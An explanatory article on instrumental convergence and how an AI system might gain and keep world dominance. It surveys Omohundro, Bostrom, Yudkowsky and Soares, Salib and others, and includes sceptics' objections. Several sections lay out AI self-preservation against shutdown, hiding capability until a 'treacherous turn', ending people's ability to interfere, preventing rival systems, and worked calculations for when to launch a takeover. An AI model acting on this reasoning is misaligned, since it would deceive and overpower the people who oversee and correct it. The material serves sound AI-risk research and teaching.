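# Instrumental subgoals that would help an AI system gain and keep dominance

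## Final goals, subgoals and what dominance means

An instrumental subgoal is an aim that an agent pursues because it helps the agent achieve something else it wants. Since the late 2000s, researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued that systems with very different purposes would share many subgoals. Some of these, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, could bring a system into conflict with people. In the extreme case, the system would seek control over the world. To gain it, the system would have to become far more capable, deal with anyone who could defeat it, and keep people from switching it off or altering it in the meantime. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems would behave this way.

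### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to see her brother in San Francisco. Seeing him is the final goal, and buying a plane ticket is a subgoal. If he turns up at her door, she no longer needs the ticket.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), also uses plane tickets to guard against a common misreading. Everybody on a plane has a ticket, but they bought it to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets or have a special urge to buy them. An AI system could likewise gather computing power without any built-in appetite for it. The article also points out that a $20,000 ticket would get the woman to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. A subgoal therefore has to be better than the other ways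 of reaching the goal, not just better than doing nothing.

Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it acts to reach a goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro counts any system as intelligent if it tries to reach a goal by taking the actions most likely to reach it, whatever the system is made of. The usual way to make this precise comes from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an action's expected utility is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

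Omohundro's standing example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. Such a robot can acquire survival as a subgoal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody unplugs it before it plays any of them. Its expected total is 800 games. If it could cut that chance to 5 per cent by spending time worth 10 games, the total would rise to 0.95 × 990, or about 940, and it would take the precaution. If the precaution took time worth 200 games, the total would fall to 760, and the robot would not take it. The robot values survival only as a means to winning at chess, so it protects itself only when doing so increases the number of games it expects to win.

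### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2007) gave the first well-known list of such subgoals in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A goal-seeking system would study its own workings and improve itself. As it improved itself, it would spell out its goals as a utility function, so that later versions kept serving them, and it would act more and more like the rational agent of economic theory. It would protect its utility function from modification, the mechanism that measures its success from corruption, and itself from harm. It would also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

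The chess robot has a reason for each of these drives. A faster search algorithm would improve every later game. Money would pay for chess books and tutors. If somebody tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess. The drive to guard the measure of success protects against a danger from inside the system. If the robot's goal were to raise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it could raise the number directly without playing chess. Five years later, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) sorted the drives into four groups (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and put protection of the utility function under self-protection.

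The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took over the idea but not the word. "Drive" suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist, he objected, whereas most people file tax returns and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His own list has five categories:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
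- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent's final goals stay as they are. An agent with altered goals would stop working for its present ones. Bostrom considers this in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself and need not care which copy lives on.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection, by which he means more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
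- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, space, time, matter and energy could serve almost any goal.

Bostrom notes exceptions to these. For example, an agent might change one of its final goals to make a promise credible to partners who can inspect its goals, or discard part of its utility function if storing it takes too many resources given how little it is likely to matter.

The instrumental convergence thesis unites the list. Bostrom writes that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and would do so "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Critics mostly attack this inference from a subgoal's usefulness to its pursuit. Bostrom's companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence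 could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The Arbital article gives a stricter test of whether a subgoal is useful for a wide range of goals. The candidate goals are all the utility functions that a program of 20 to 1,000 bits can express, except those that no realistic computer could work with. For each remaining function *U*, π is the plan with the highest expected utility that an agent could find. A class of plans *X*, such as all plans that involve gathering more energy, is convergent if π falls within *X* for at least 90 per cent of the functions. The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and nobody can run the search, so the test relies on judgement about what the best plans would look like. Because the test allows exceptions, the thesis is a claim about defaults. A system that must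 make paperclips without using superconductors will not build superconducting cables, however useful they are to systems with other goals, and engineers might build other exceptions on purpose.

The thesis also does not specify what an agent would do from one moment to the next. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) compare this to playing against a much stronger chess program. The human player can be very confident about who will win without being able to predict the program's next move.

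### Dominance, and gaining it as against keeping it

Neither list includes world domination. Dominance means control over the course of events that no other actor, or group of actors, can prevent or reverse. It is much more than power, which is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A large state, for example, has plenty of power, but other states can still check it.

The nearest established term is decisive strategic advantage, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom separately asks whether the leading project would use such an advantage to form a singleton, his word for a single agency strong enough to settle every major problem of global coordination. Readers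 who discussed the guide noted that the United States was for a few years the only country with atomic bombs and did not try to take over the world with them, but they disagreed about whether it could have. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry to the German invasion.

An AI system can be very capable without having a decisive strategic advantage. Grace notes that all the copies of a system could together outdo the rest of humanity and still dominate nobody, because different parties might control different copies. A small group would also need an enormous lead. In a guest contribution to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but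 unlikely. One reader replied that a project would not need to outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower the armies, which are a small part of the economy.

A system could fall well short of this and still do terrible harm. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala adds that an AI system that turned on its creators might only be trying to gain more room to act on its own, not to take over the world.

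Taking control does not guarantee keeping it. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may require a position that neither existing nor future attacks can overturn. Whether a technology is sufficient also depends on the period, since one that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, use a definition that requires the holder to be able "to sustain that position indefinitely". They think it is far from clear that AI will give any state such a position. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, and its rivals might catch up later. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, also describe a danger from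 within the victorious state, where whoever commands its AI system could use it to overthrow the government.

Patell and Guest write about states, but an AI system in the same position would face the same difficulty. If it had a one per cent chance of losing control each year, its chance of still being in control after a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. An agent whose goal stretches far into the future therefore has reason to care about small risks, and about rivals that do not exist yet.

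### Capability gain, threat removal and reducing interference

Three subgoals matter most for gaining and keeping dominance. Capability gain is any increase in what an agent can do, through better thinking, better technology or more resources. Threat removal means ending the ability of present or future rivals to defeat or displace the agent. Reducing interference means lowering the chance that others stop, correct, retrain or slow the agent.

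Removing threats and reducing interference are easy to confuse. A threat is an actor that could defeat or replace the agent, such as a competing laboratory that is about to finish a stronger system but has no control over the agent's training. Interference comes from actors that can stop or correct the agent, such as operators who hold an off switch but may have no wish to defeat it.

However, one actor can be both a source of interference and a threat. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, list the opponents that a self-improving AI system might meet on its way to world power: its owners or creators, nation states, other teams working on AI, other AI systems, and hypothetical future enemies. Creators who can turn the system off are a source of interference. If they also start a second copy with different goals, they become a threat as well,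 because they have created a rival.

Most of the items on the two lists fit under these headings.

| Subgoal | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Self-improvement; clear goals and rational behaviour; acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Cognitive enhancement; technological perfection; resource acquisition |
| Threat removal | No separate item; follows from self-protection and resource acquisition | No separate item; follows from self-preservation, goal-content integrity and resource acquisition |
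| Reducing interference | Self-protection; protecting the utility function | Self-preservation; goal-content integrity |

Omohundro's drive to guard the measure of success has no row, because the danger it answers comes mainly from the agent's own shortcuts.

Omohundro and Bostrom both treat removing threats as a subgoal that follows from an agent's other goals. Omohundro's chess robot begins with the subgoal of keeping the roboticist from unplugging it. He argues that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying, it acquires the further subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. Bostrom raises the idea only in his conclusion, where he writes that an agent would often have reason, if it could, "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A footnote adds that humans might be among them. Turchin and Denkenberger go further and treat winning power over actual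 and possible rivals as a subgoal of any AI system whose goals have no limit in space or time.

Deriving threat removal as a subgoal takes more premises than deriving the listed items. The agent must have something to lose, whether its existence, its goals or its resources, and another actor must be able to take it away. Removing that actor must also serve the agent better than defending against it, trading with it or leaving it alone. Whether it does depends on how strong each side is and what the agent would lose in a fight, so threat removal is a less general subgoal than self-preservation.

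Some writers hold that a capable agent would seek dominance given almost any open-ended goal, meaning a final goal that it could always serve better with more resources or more time. Others think the agent would seek dominance only under certain conditions, such as when a bid for control is likely to succeed and the alternatives are poor. Sceptics hold that the arguments do not show that open-ended goals would lead an agent to seek dominance.

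## The case that open-ended goals lead to seeking dominance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nearly any superintelligence would try to gain control over the world. A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. They explain why in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The system they imagine doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it cares about many strange things, and keeping people alive, happy and free is not the best way to get any of them.

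Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion, more cautiously, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that its final goal could easily be something like calculating the digits of pi. Even that goal would often give it reason to acquire unlimited resources, including the atoms that make up people. He concluded that humanity could easily become extinct, though he admitted his reasoning had loose ends.

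### From an open-ended goal to control

The argument starts with open-ended goals. A system that calculates digits of pi, for example, can always use another computer. Some goals that look modest are open-ended too. On another page of the online material, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It could still spend energy on becoming more certain that the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

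Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build fortifications, or computers that work out better uses for the resources it already has. The benefit might be very small, but getting the extra matter would take little effort. Once the agent could build a self-copying space probe, launching one would be enough to begin settling a large part of the universe. Bostrom limits this reasoning to agents with advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent that would need a large share of its resources to expand may do better to use them directly on its goal.

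The agent cannot use resources that others hold, so sharing leaves it with less. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would prefer to share the universe with as few others as possible, "ideally none". In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18, and Arnault does not give that much to anyone who asks. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the system could take the energy of both the Sun and the Earth.

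People might offer to trade for their share. However, Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, doubt that people could negotiate with an AI system any more than chimpanzees can negotiate with humans. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* supports this doubt with numbers. In its example, a person can make a hundred cat videos a day, and the whole of history lasts one day. Suppose an AI system that wants cat videos could make more than five million with the person's resources, and a failed attempt to seize them would lose it only the trade. It would then try to seize them even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000. Trade therefore protects people only if they already have some way of making seizure unattractive.

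Other actors could also leave the agent worse off than it is now. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might destroy the first or force it to divide its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing this "an urgent goal, with a deadline that the ASI [artificial superintelligence] doesn't control." Because of this deadline, a young system might even act before it is ready.

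The last part of the argument is that a plan is less reliable when it depends on other people. Suppose a plan depends on ten decisions by other people, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going the agent's way. The chance that all ten go its way is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). A plan that depends on nobody else avoids that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to prefer direct control to persuasion or cooperation, other things being equal. They also expect it to prefer fast plans, since less can go wrong in a week than in a hundred years.

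The reasoning so far does not specify the agent's final goal. A dominant agent could use all available resources, stop others from building competitors, and carry out its plans without anyone's consent. Nearly any agent with an open-ended goal would therefore accept dominance if it could get it without risk or sacrifice. Whether the agent would take a risk to get it depends on the goal.

### Sharing compared with a bid for control

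In an example with invented numbers, an agent can either share the world with others and be certain of having half of all resources, or bid for dominance and get everything with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The agent values having everything at 1 and having nothing at 0.

| How value depends on resources | Sharing | Bid for dominance | The bid is better if its chance of success is above |
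|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in line with resources | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rises with their square root | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Half of all resources is enough | 1.00 | 0.60 | Never better |
| Anything short of everything is worthless | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

An agent that values resources in proportion to their square root has an open-ended goal, because it always prefers more. It would still choose to share the world equally over a 0.6 chance of controlling all of it, because the second half is worth less to it than the first. An open-ended goal is therefore not enough to make a risky bid worthwhile. At those odds, the value the agent gets must also rise almost in proportion to its resources, or be low without complete control.

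Bostrom uses this difference to explain why people and states rarely gamble for total control. Most people would not stake all their capital on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it. A state would not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. An agent whose goal gave every extra unit of resources the same value would be indifferent between taking and refusing either gamble, and would take both if the odds were slightly better. Bostrom thinks an AI system could have such a goal, which he calls an "unbounded aggregative utility function".

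Bostrom lists other restraints on people that an AI system might lack. People often follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, or stop looking once an outcome is good enough. They are also deterred by uncertainty about what would follow a seizure of power, and by the moral wrong and human harm involved. Conspirators also have to worry about betraying one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so all sixty have some reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified agent would not have this problem. However, Bostrom claims only that the restraints that come from human goals and decision rules "need not" apply to AI systems, which leaves open how likely developers are to build a system without them.

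The strong view depends less on the shape of the goal if success is nearly certain. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, even the square-root agent would make the bid. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system that could wait until its chances were about that good, unless a competitor forced it to move earlier.

Even then, whether a system has reason to fight depends on how much it would gain. In the sunlight example, sparing Earth would mean giving up less than one part in two billion of the sunlight the superintelligence could collect. If it had to risk everything to take that last fraction, and it valued resources in proportion to their amount, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below one in two billion. The example therefore explains why a system already in control might not bother to spare Earth, but it gives almost no reason for a system that could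 still lose to fight. That reason would have to come from what people might do, such as building a competitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many preferences at once, as people do. A diver who runs out of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not stockpile it. People's wish to make the world better has no such limit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if even one of a system's preferences has no limit, the system will want all the remaining resources for that preference.

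This is correct if the system can get the resources without giving anything up, but it would not necessarily gamble for them. Suppose that 90 per cent of what the system values needs no more than half of all resources, and that the other 10 per cent rises in proportion to its resources. Sharing equally would give it 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of what it values. If a failed bid for dominance would leave it with nothing, the bid would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success.

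Some unintended preferences may also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which good people feel too, but which would drive almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat. The clearest candidate is an AI system's desire for a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which developers could easily arrange. Redwood Research does not expect satisfying such preferences to work indefinitely, because the systems might become vastly more powerful than humanity.

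Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a system with limited wants would leave people safe. A system content with a single galaxy might still regard people as a threat, because they could build a rival system that wanted the same galaxy. It would also begin its work on Earth, and if it did not care about people, it might make the planet uninhabitable because Earth's resources were closest.

### The subgoals that dominance would require

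Dominance is a subgoal that has its own subgoals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine being a new superintelligence and list what they would try to achieve.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how the system would prevent interference. It would avoid alarming anyone who could shut it down, make sure it would survive a shutdown, and build supply chains and factories that it controlled. It would then end people's ability to disrupt it. To prevent competition, it would stop other projects, and its own developer, from creating powerful AI systems. It would also remove humanity's ability to create them later, or become so strong that no newcomer could threaten it. They put large gains in power last, although they expect the system to look for discreet improvements from the start.

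Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* gives a longer list, which includes gathering resources, defending them and preventing competitors from coming into existence. It also names strategies that probably would not be useful for most goals, such as keeping people alive to trade with them, or because the system already has enough resources for all its other goals.

An agent that had no interest in dominance would still have reason to pursue some of these aims.

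| Aim | How it would help with dominance | Value to an agent that does not seek dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving a shutdown | The agent can still make a bid later | High; Omohundro's chess robot has the same reason |
| Giving people no cause for alarm | The agent gains time to grow | Some, if people might otherwise correct it |
| Owning supply chains and factories | People can no longer halt its work by refusing to help | Some, as insurance against disasters, though trade may be cheaper |
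| Ending people's ability to interfere | Nobody can reverse its control | Little, unless it expects people to keep trying to stop it |
| Preventing competitors permanently | No later system can displace it | Little, unless a competitor might destroy it |
| Better reasoning and technology | Every other aim becomes easier | High |

Subgoals that serve many purposes are poor evidence that an AI system seeks dominance. A system that gathers computing power or resists being switched off might only want to finish its task. Permanently preventing anyone else from building advanced AI would be much stronger evidence, because few agents content with a share of power would go to that trouble.

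### Bostrom's phases of a takeover

Bostrom also describes how a superintelligence might gain control, assuming that it wants to and that it has no equal in the world. He divides the process into four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers create a seed AI, meaning a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first its programmers do most of the work.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one, and its abilities rise rapidly.
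3. Covert preparation. The system makes a long-term plan and acquires resources and influence outside its developers' control. It may conceal how capable it has become.
4. Overt implementation. The system is now strong enough to pursue its goal openly. It might begin by eliminating people and any machines of theirs that could oppose it.

In the second phase, the system becomes extremely good at improving intelligence and uses that skill to acquire five others: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

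Gaining capabilities comes first in this account because the later phases depend on it. Reducing interference matters most in the third phase, when the system has become dangerous enough to alarm people but could still lose to them. Removing threats by force comes last, and Bostrom thinks a system that was sure people could not harm it might not target them at all. Its construction projects could still kill them by destroying their habitat.

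Yudkowsky and Soares put security before growth, but their scenario begins later, when the system is already superintelligent and people could still shut it down.

Bostrom calls an AI system's change from cooperation to open conflict the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he warns that a system might behave well in every test while it is weak because good behaviour is its best strategy. It might even let its programmers shut it down if it expects them to give its successor similar goals.

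MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise predicts that a superintelligence would give no cause for concern until it was confident of winning. It calls predicting the details "a relatively doomed venture", but expects the system to depend on people only briefly, partly because people are likely to hand over more and more infrastructure to AI in the meantime.

Arbital's list suggests that the system would wait to act until the risk of further delay, such as the arrival of a rival, outweighed the improvement in its chances. Suppose that waiting a year would raise its chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, but that there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival appears during the year and makes success impossible. The chance of success after waiting is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so the system would act now. If the chance of a rival were only 2 per cent,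 the chance of success after waiting would be about 93 per cent, and the system would wait.

All of this assumes that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts it. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant, but Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be no more dominant over people than an elephant is over a mouse. If so, self-improvement might not give the system the lead it would need in the later phases.

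### Coalitions of AI systems

Some people hope to prevent any single system from becoming dominant by creating several superintelligences that keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument would apply to the group once its members agreed to divide the available resources. If ten members had equal shares, admitting an eleventh would reduce each share from 10 to about 9 per cent, so the members would want to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. The group could be dominant even if no single member was, and people outside it would be little better off than under a single ruler.

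The members might still admit a newcomer that brought resources or would be hard to fight. They would also face the problem that Bostrom describes among human conspirators. If nine members could expel the tenth, eight could later expel the ninth, so each member would have a reason to oppose the first expulsion. That would help to protect existing members but not outsiders.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks that a world with many powerful AI systems is more likely than one with a single ruler. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware is slow to expand, and the leading systems are close in capability, so self-improvement would probably not put one system far ahead before its rivals caught up. The others could also form coalitions against any system that threatened to dominate, as states have often done. Millidge thinks many systems might keep competing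 and cooperating in a fairly stable balance. Such a world would have its own dangers, including competition that gradually erodes the systems' values and failures to coordinate.

These coalitions would form to stop one system from becoming too strong, whereas the coalition Yudkowsky and Soares describe would form to keep others out. The same group could do both. Bostrom writes that the reasons for acquiring resources become complicated when a superintelligence cannot be sure it has no equals, and that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations.

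## Gaining capability: better thinking, technology and resources

An AI system trying to control the world would have to become stronger than everyone who might oppose it. Better thinking, better technology and more resources would each help in a different way.

### How each kind of gain would help

Better thinking makes a plan more likely to work. Suppose a bid for control has twenty steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, the plan has about a 36 per cent chance. Raising each step's chance to 99 per cent through better planning raises the plan's chance to about 82 per cent.

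More information or intelligence is not always useful to an agent. In formal models, according to Bostrom, a piece of information is worth the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus the expected value of the best decision made without it. Information that would never change a decision is therefore worth nothing. Intelligence also takes time, storage and computing power, so an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

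Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement is most valuable to an agent that has a fairly open-ended goal and could become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage and shape the whole future to suit its goal, so an improvement that put it ahead of its competitors could bring it almost everything it cares about. The same improvement would help an agent much less if it were far behind, or had many equals and no prospect of overtaking them.

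Better technology would let a software agent think faster on the hardware it already has, and build more with less material and energy. It could also provide what planning alone cannot, such as factories that need no human workers. The agent would have to weigh these benefits against the time and resources needed to develop the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has.

Technology that helps an agent gain control may make control harder to keep. Bostrom notes that a singleton unsure of its stability might avoid inventions that would help rebels or make a collapse more destructive.

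Resources include computing power, money and copies of the system itself. More computing power would let a system think faster, run for longer or run more copies. If a thousand copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they could do about 200 years of one person's work in a week, provided the work could be divided among them. Each copy would start with everything the original had learned, whereas a human organisation that wanted a thousand more experts would have to find or train them. Spare resources could also be used for backups and defences, which would help the system keep control.

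An AI system could use money to buy computing power, equipment and human labour, but unless it could defend what it owned, it would need other people to honour its claim to that money. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed a system that traded shares so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. One replied that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated such dominance. A system might also take resources instead of buying them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, the choice depends on which would gain it more.

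### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's six superpowers are the skills he thinks would matter most to an AI system seeking control. *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each would be for.

| Superpower | What it would help the system to achieve |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing what people do and escaping their control |
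| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technological research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on its other aims |

Intelligence amplification is the most important item on the list if Bostrom is right that a system could use it to acquire the other five.

The capability a system would need depends heavily on who opposes it. Bostrom imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own existence, internally coordinated and free of opponents. He thinks such an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with fairly modest abilities, and that human intelligence would be enough. An AI system on Earth today would need a large lead because billions of people would be in its way, not because expansion itself is so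 hard.

Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to measure. One commenter on the guide asked whether humans became powerful through general intelligence or through a better ability to store and pass on knowledge. Another pointed out that human capabilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years without a comparable change in the human brain. On this view, a very intelligent system would still need accumulated knowledge, equipment and time to become powerful. But AI systems already learn from much of what people have written, so they would not have to repeat all of that history.

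### Growth that feeds on itself

Capability can help an agent gain more capability. Profits can pay for more computers, which can do more research, which can lead to better algorithms and larger profits. An agent that goes through this process modestly faster than another can become much stronger.

Suppose that two agents start out equally capable, and that one's capability grows by 10 per cent a month and the other's by 5 per cent. After 24 months the faster agent is about 9.8 times as capable as at the start (1.10^24) and the slower one about 3.2 times (1.05^24), so the faster one leads by about 3.1 to 1. If the slower agent had started out twice as capable as the faster one, it would have lost its lead after about 15 months.

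Even a 3.1 to 1 advantage may not mean dominance. If five slower rivals could fully combine their strength, the faster agent would still be weaker than the group after 24 months and would not match it until about month 35. The calculation also assumes that both growth rates stay constant, and researchers disagree about whether they would.

Bostrom expects the leader's advantage to widen because he thinks a system's resistance to further improvement, which he calls recalcitrance, will fall as the system improves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, so that each further gain takes longer than the last. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the two views and write that a shrinking lead would result in several AI systems of similar power.

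A simple model shows how much this matters. Two systems start with a capability of 1 and follow the same growth path, but one starts six months before the other. In the formulas, *t* is the number of months since a system started. The last three columns show the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, with time measured from the leader's start.

| Monthly percentage growth | Capability after *t* months | Lead at 6 months | Lead at 12 months | Lead at 18 months |
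|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 1 / (1 − *t*/20) | 1.43 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| Stays at 10 per cent | 1.1^*t* | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Slows down | 1 + ln(1 + *t*) | 2.95 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

The formula in the top row reaches infinity at 20 months, so no real system could follow it for long. The difference between the rows would also affect when a system acted. A system with a widening lead could improve its chances by waiting, while one with a shrinking lead would have its best chance early, when it was still far from full strength.

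The follower may not have to repeat all the leader's work. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a second project could learn from the first one's failures or steal its secrets, as Soviet spies did with American nuclear research in the 1940s. They also calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times during one year, the second success would come only about eight hours after the first. With so short a gap, the first system would gain a useful lead only if it improved extremely fast. They concede that most real teams work on narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks.

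### The successor problem

Self-improvement could also be dangerous for the system that attempts it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI system would have the same reasons to fear a stronger AI system as people do. If people cannot be sure that a more intelligent machine will share their goals, an AI system building its own successor cannot be sure of this either.

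Suppose an AI system that wants to make paperclips builds a stronger system to do the same. If each values only the paperclips it makes itself, they will compete for metal, and the stronger one will win. The first system could try to avoid this by training its successor on exactly the same objective function, the formula that scores a system's performance during training. Salib argues that this would not be enough, because a system can learn a goal that merely correlated with a high score during training.

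He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so every key the system collected let it open another chest. The researchers then put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys, although the extra ones were useless.

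In the same way, a paperclip-making system might have learned to value bending metal into clips. Its successor might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would do better by the measure used in training, but it would be a disaster for the original system because it would use up the metal on something the original does not value. The original could not simply copy its real goals into the successor, because training spreads them over billions of numbers and nobody yet knows how to read them.

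According to Salib, whether an AI system would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a stronger system with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the system would do | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises danger, before the other two in either order | Wait until it can both improve itself and do so safely | Low |
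| Improves itself, recognises danger, can align a successor | Improve at first, then pause | Moderate |
| Improves itself, can align a successor, recognises danger | Improve without pausing | High |
| Can align a successor, before the other two in either order | Improve without pausing | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will most likely become able to recognise the danger of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To recognise the danger, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of building a capable system would leave it unaligned. People's abilities fit this ranking. Almost anyone can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has solved alignment.

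Salib adds that the orders he considers most dangerous would be likely only if alignment were fairly easy, and then people would have a good chance of solving it themselves. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

### How far the objection goes

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. The superintelligence they describe would want to design better versions of itself only as far as it could keep them aligned with its own preferences. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their online material, they suggest that an AI system might work out how to build a successor much easier to understand. They conclude that AI systems will probably improve themselves if they can.

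Many gains in capability do not require a successor. A system could gather information, use faster processors, earn money or build narrow tools that have no goals of their own. It could also run copies of itself briefly and stop them once they finished a task.

Salib replies that copying could still create rivals. If a system's goal is that *it* should bend metal, each copy will want to do the bending itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. He accepts that faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement. But he thinks people might notice a system building a semiconductor factory, and that thinking much faster could change the system's priorities. These reasons for caution are weaker than his case against training a new and more intelligent system, so his argument gives an AI much less reason to avoid acquiring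 technology and resources than to avoid training such a system.

A system might also build a successor despite the risk that the successor would not share its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system expects to achieve 10 units of what it values if it stays as it is. A successor would achieve 1,000 units if it shared the system's goal and nothing if it did not. If the system values every unit equally, building the successor is better than never building one when the chance of a shared goal is above 1 per cent. If value rises with the square root of the number of units, the chance must be above 10 per cent.

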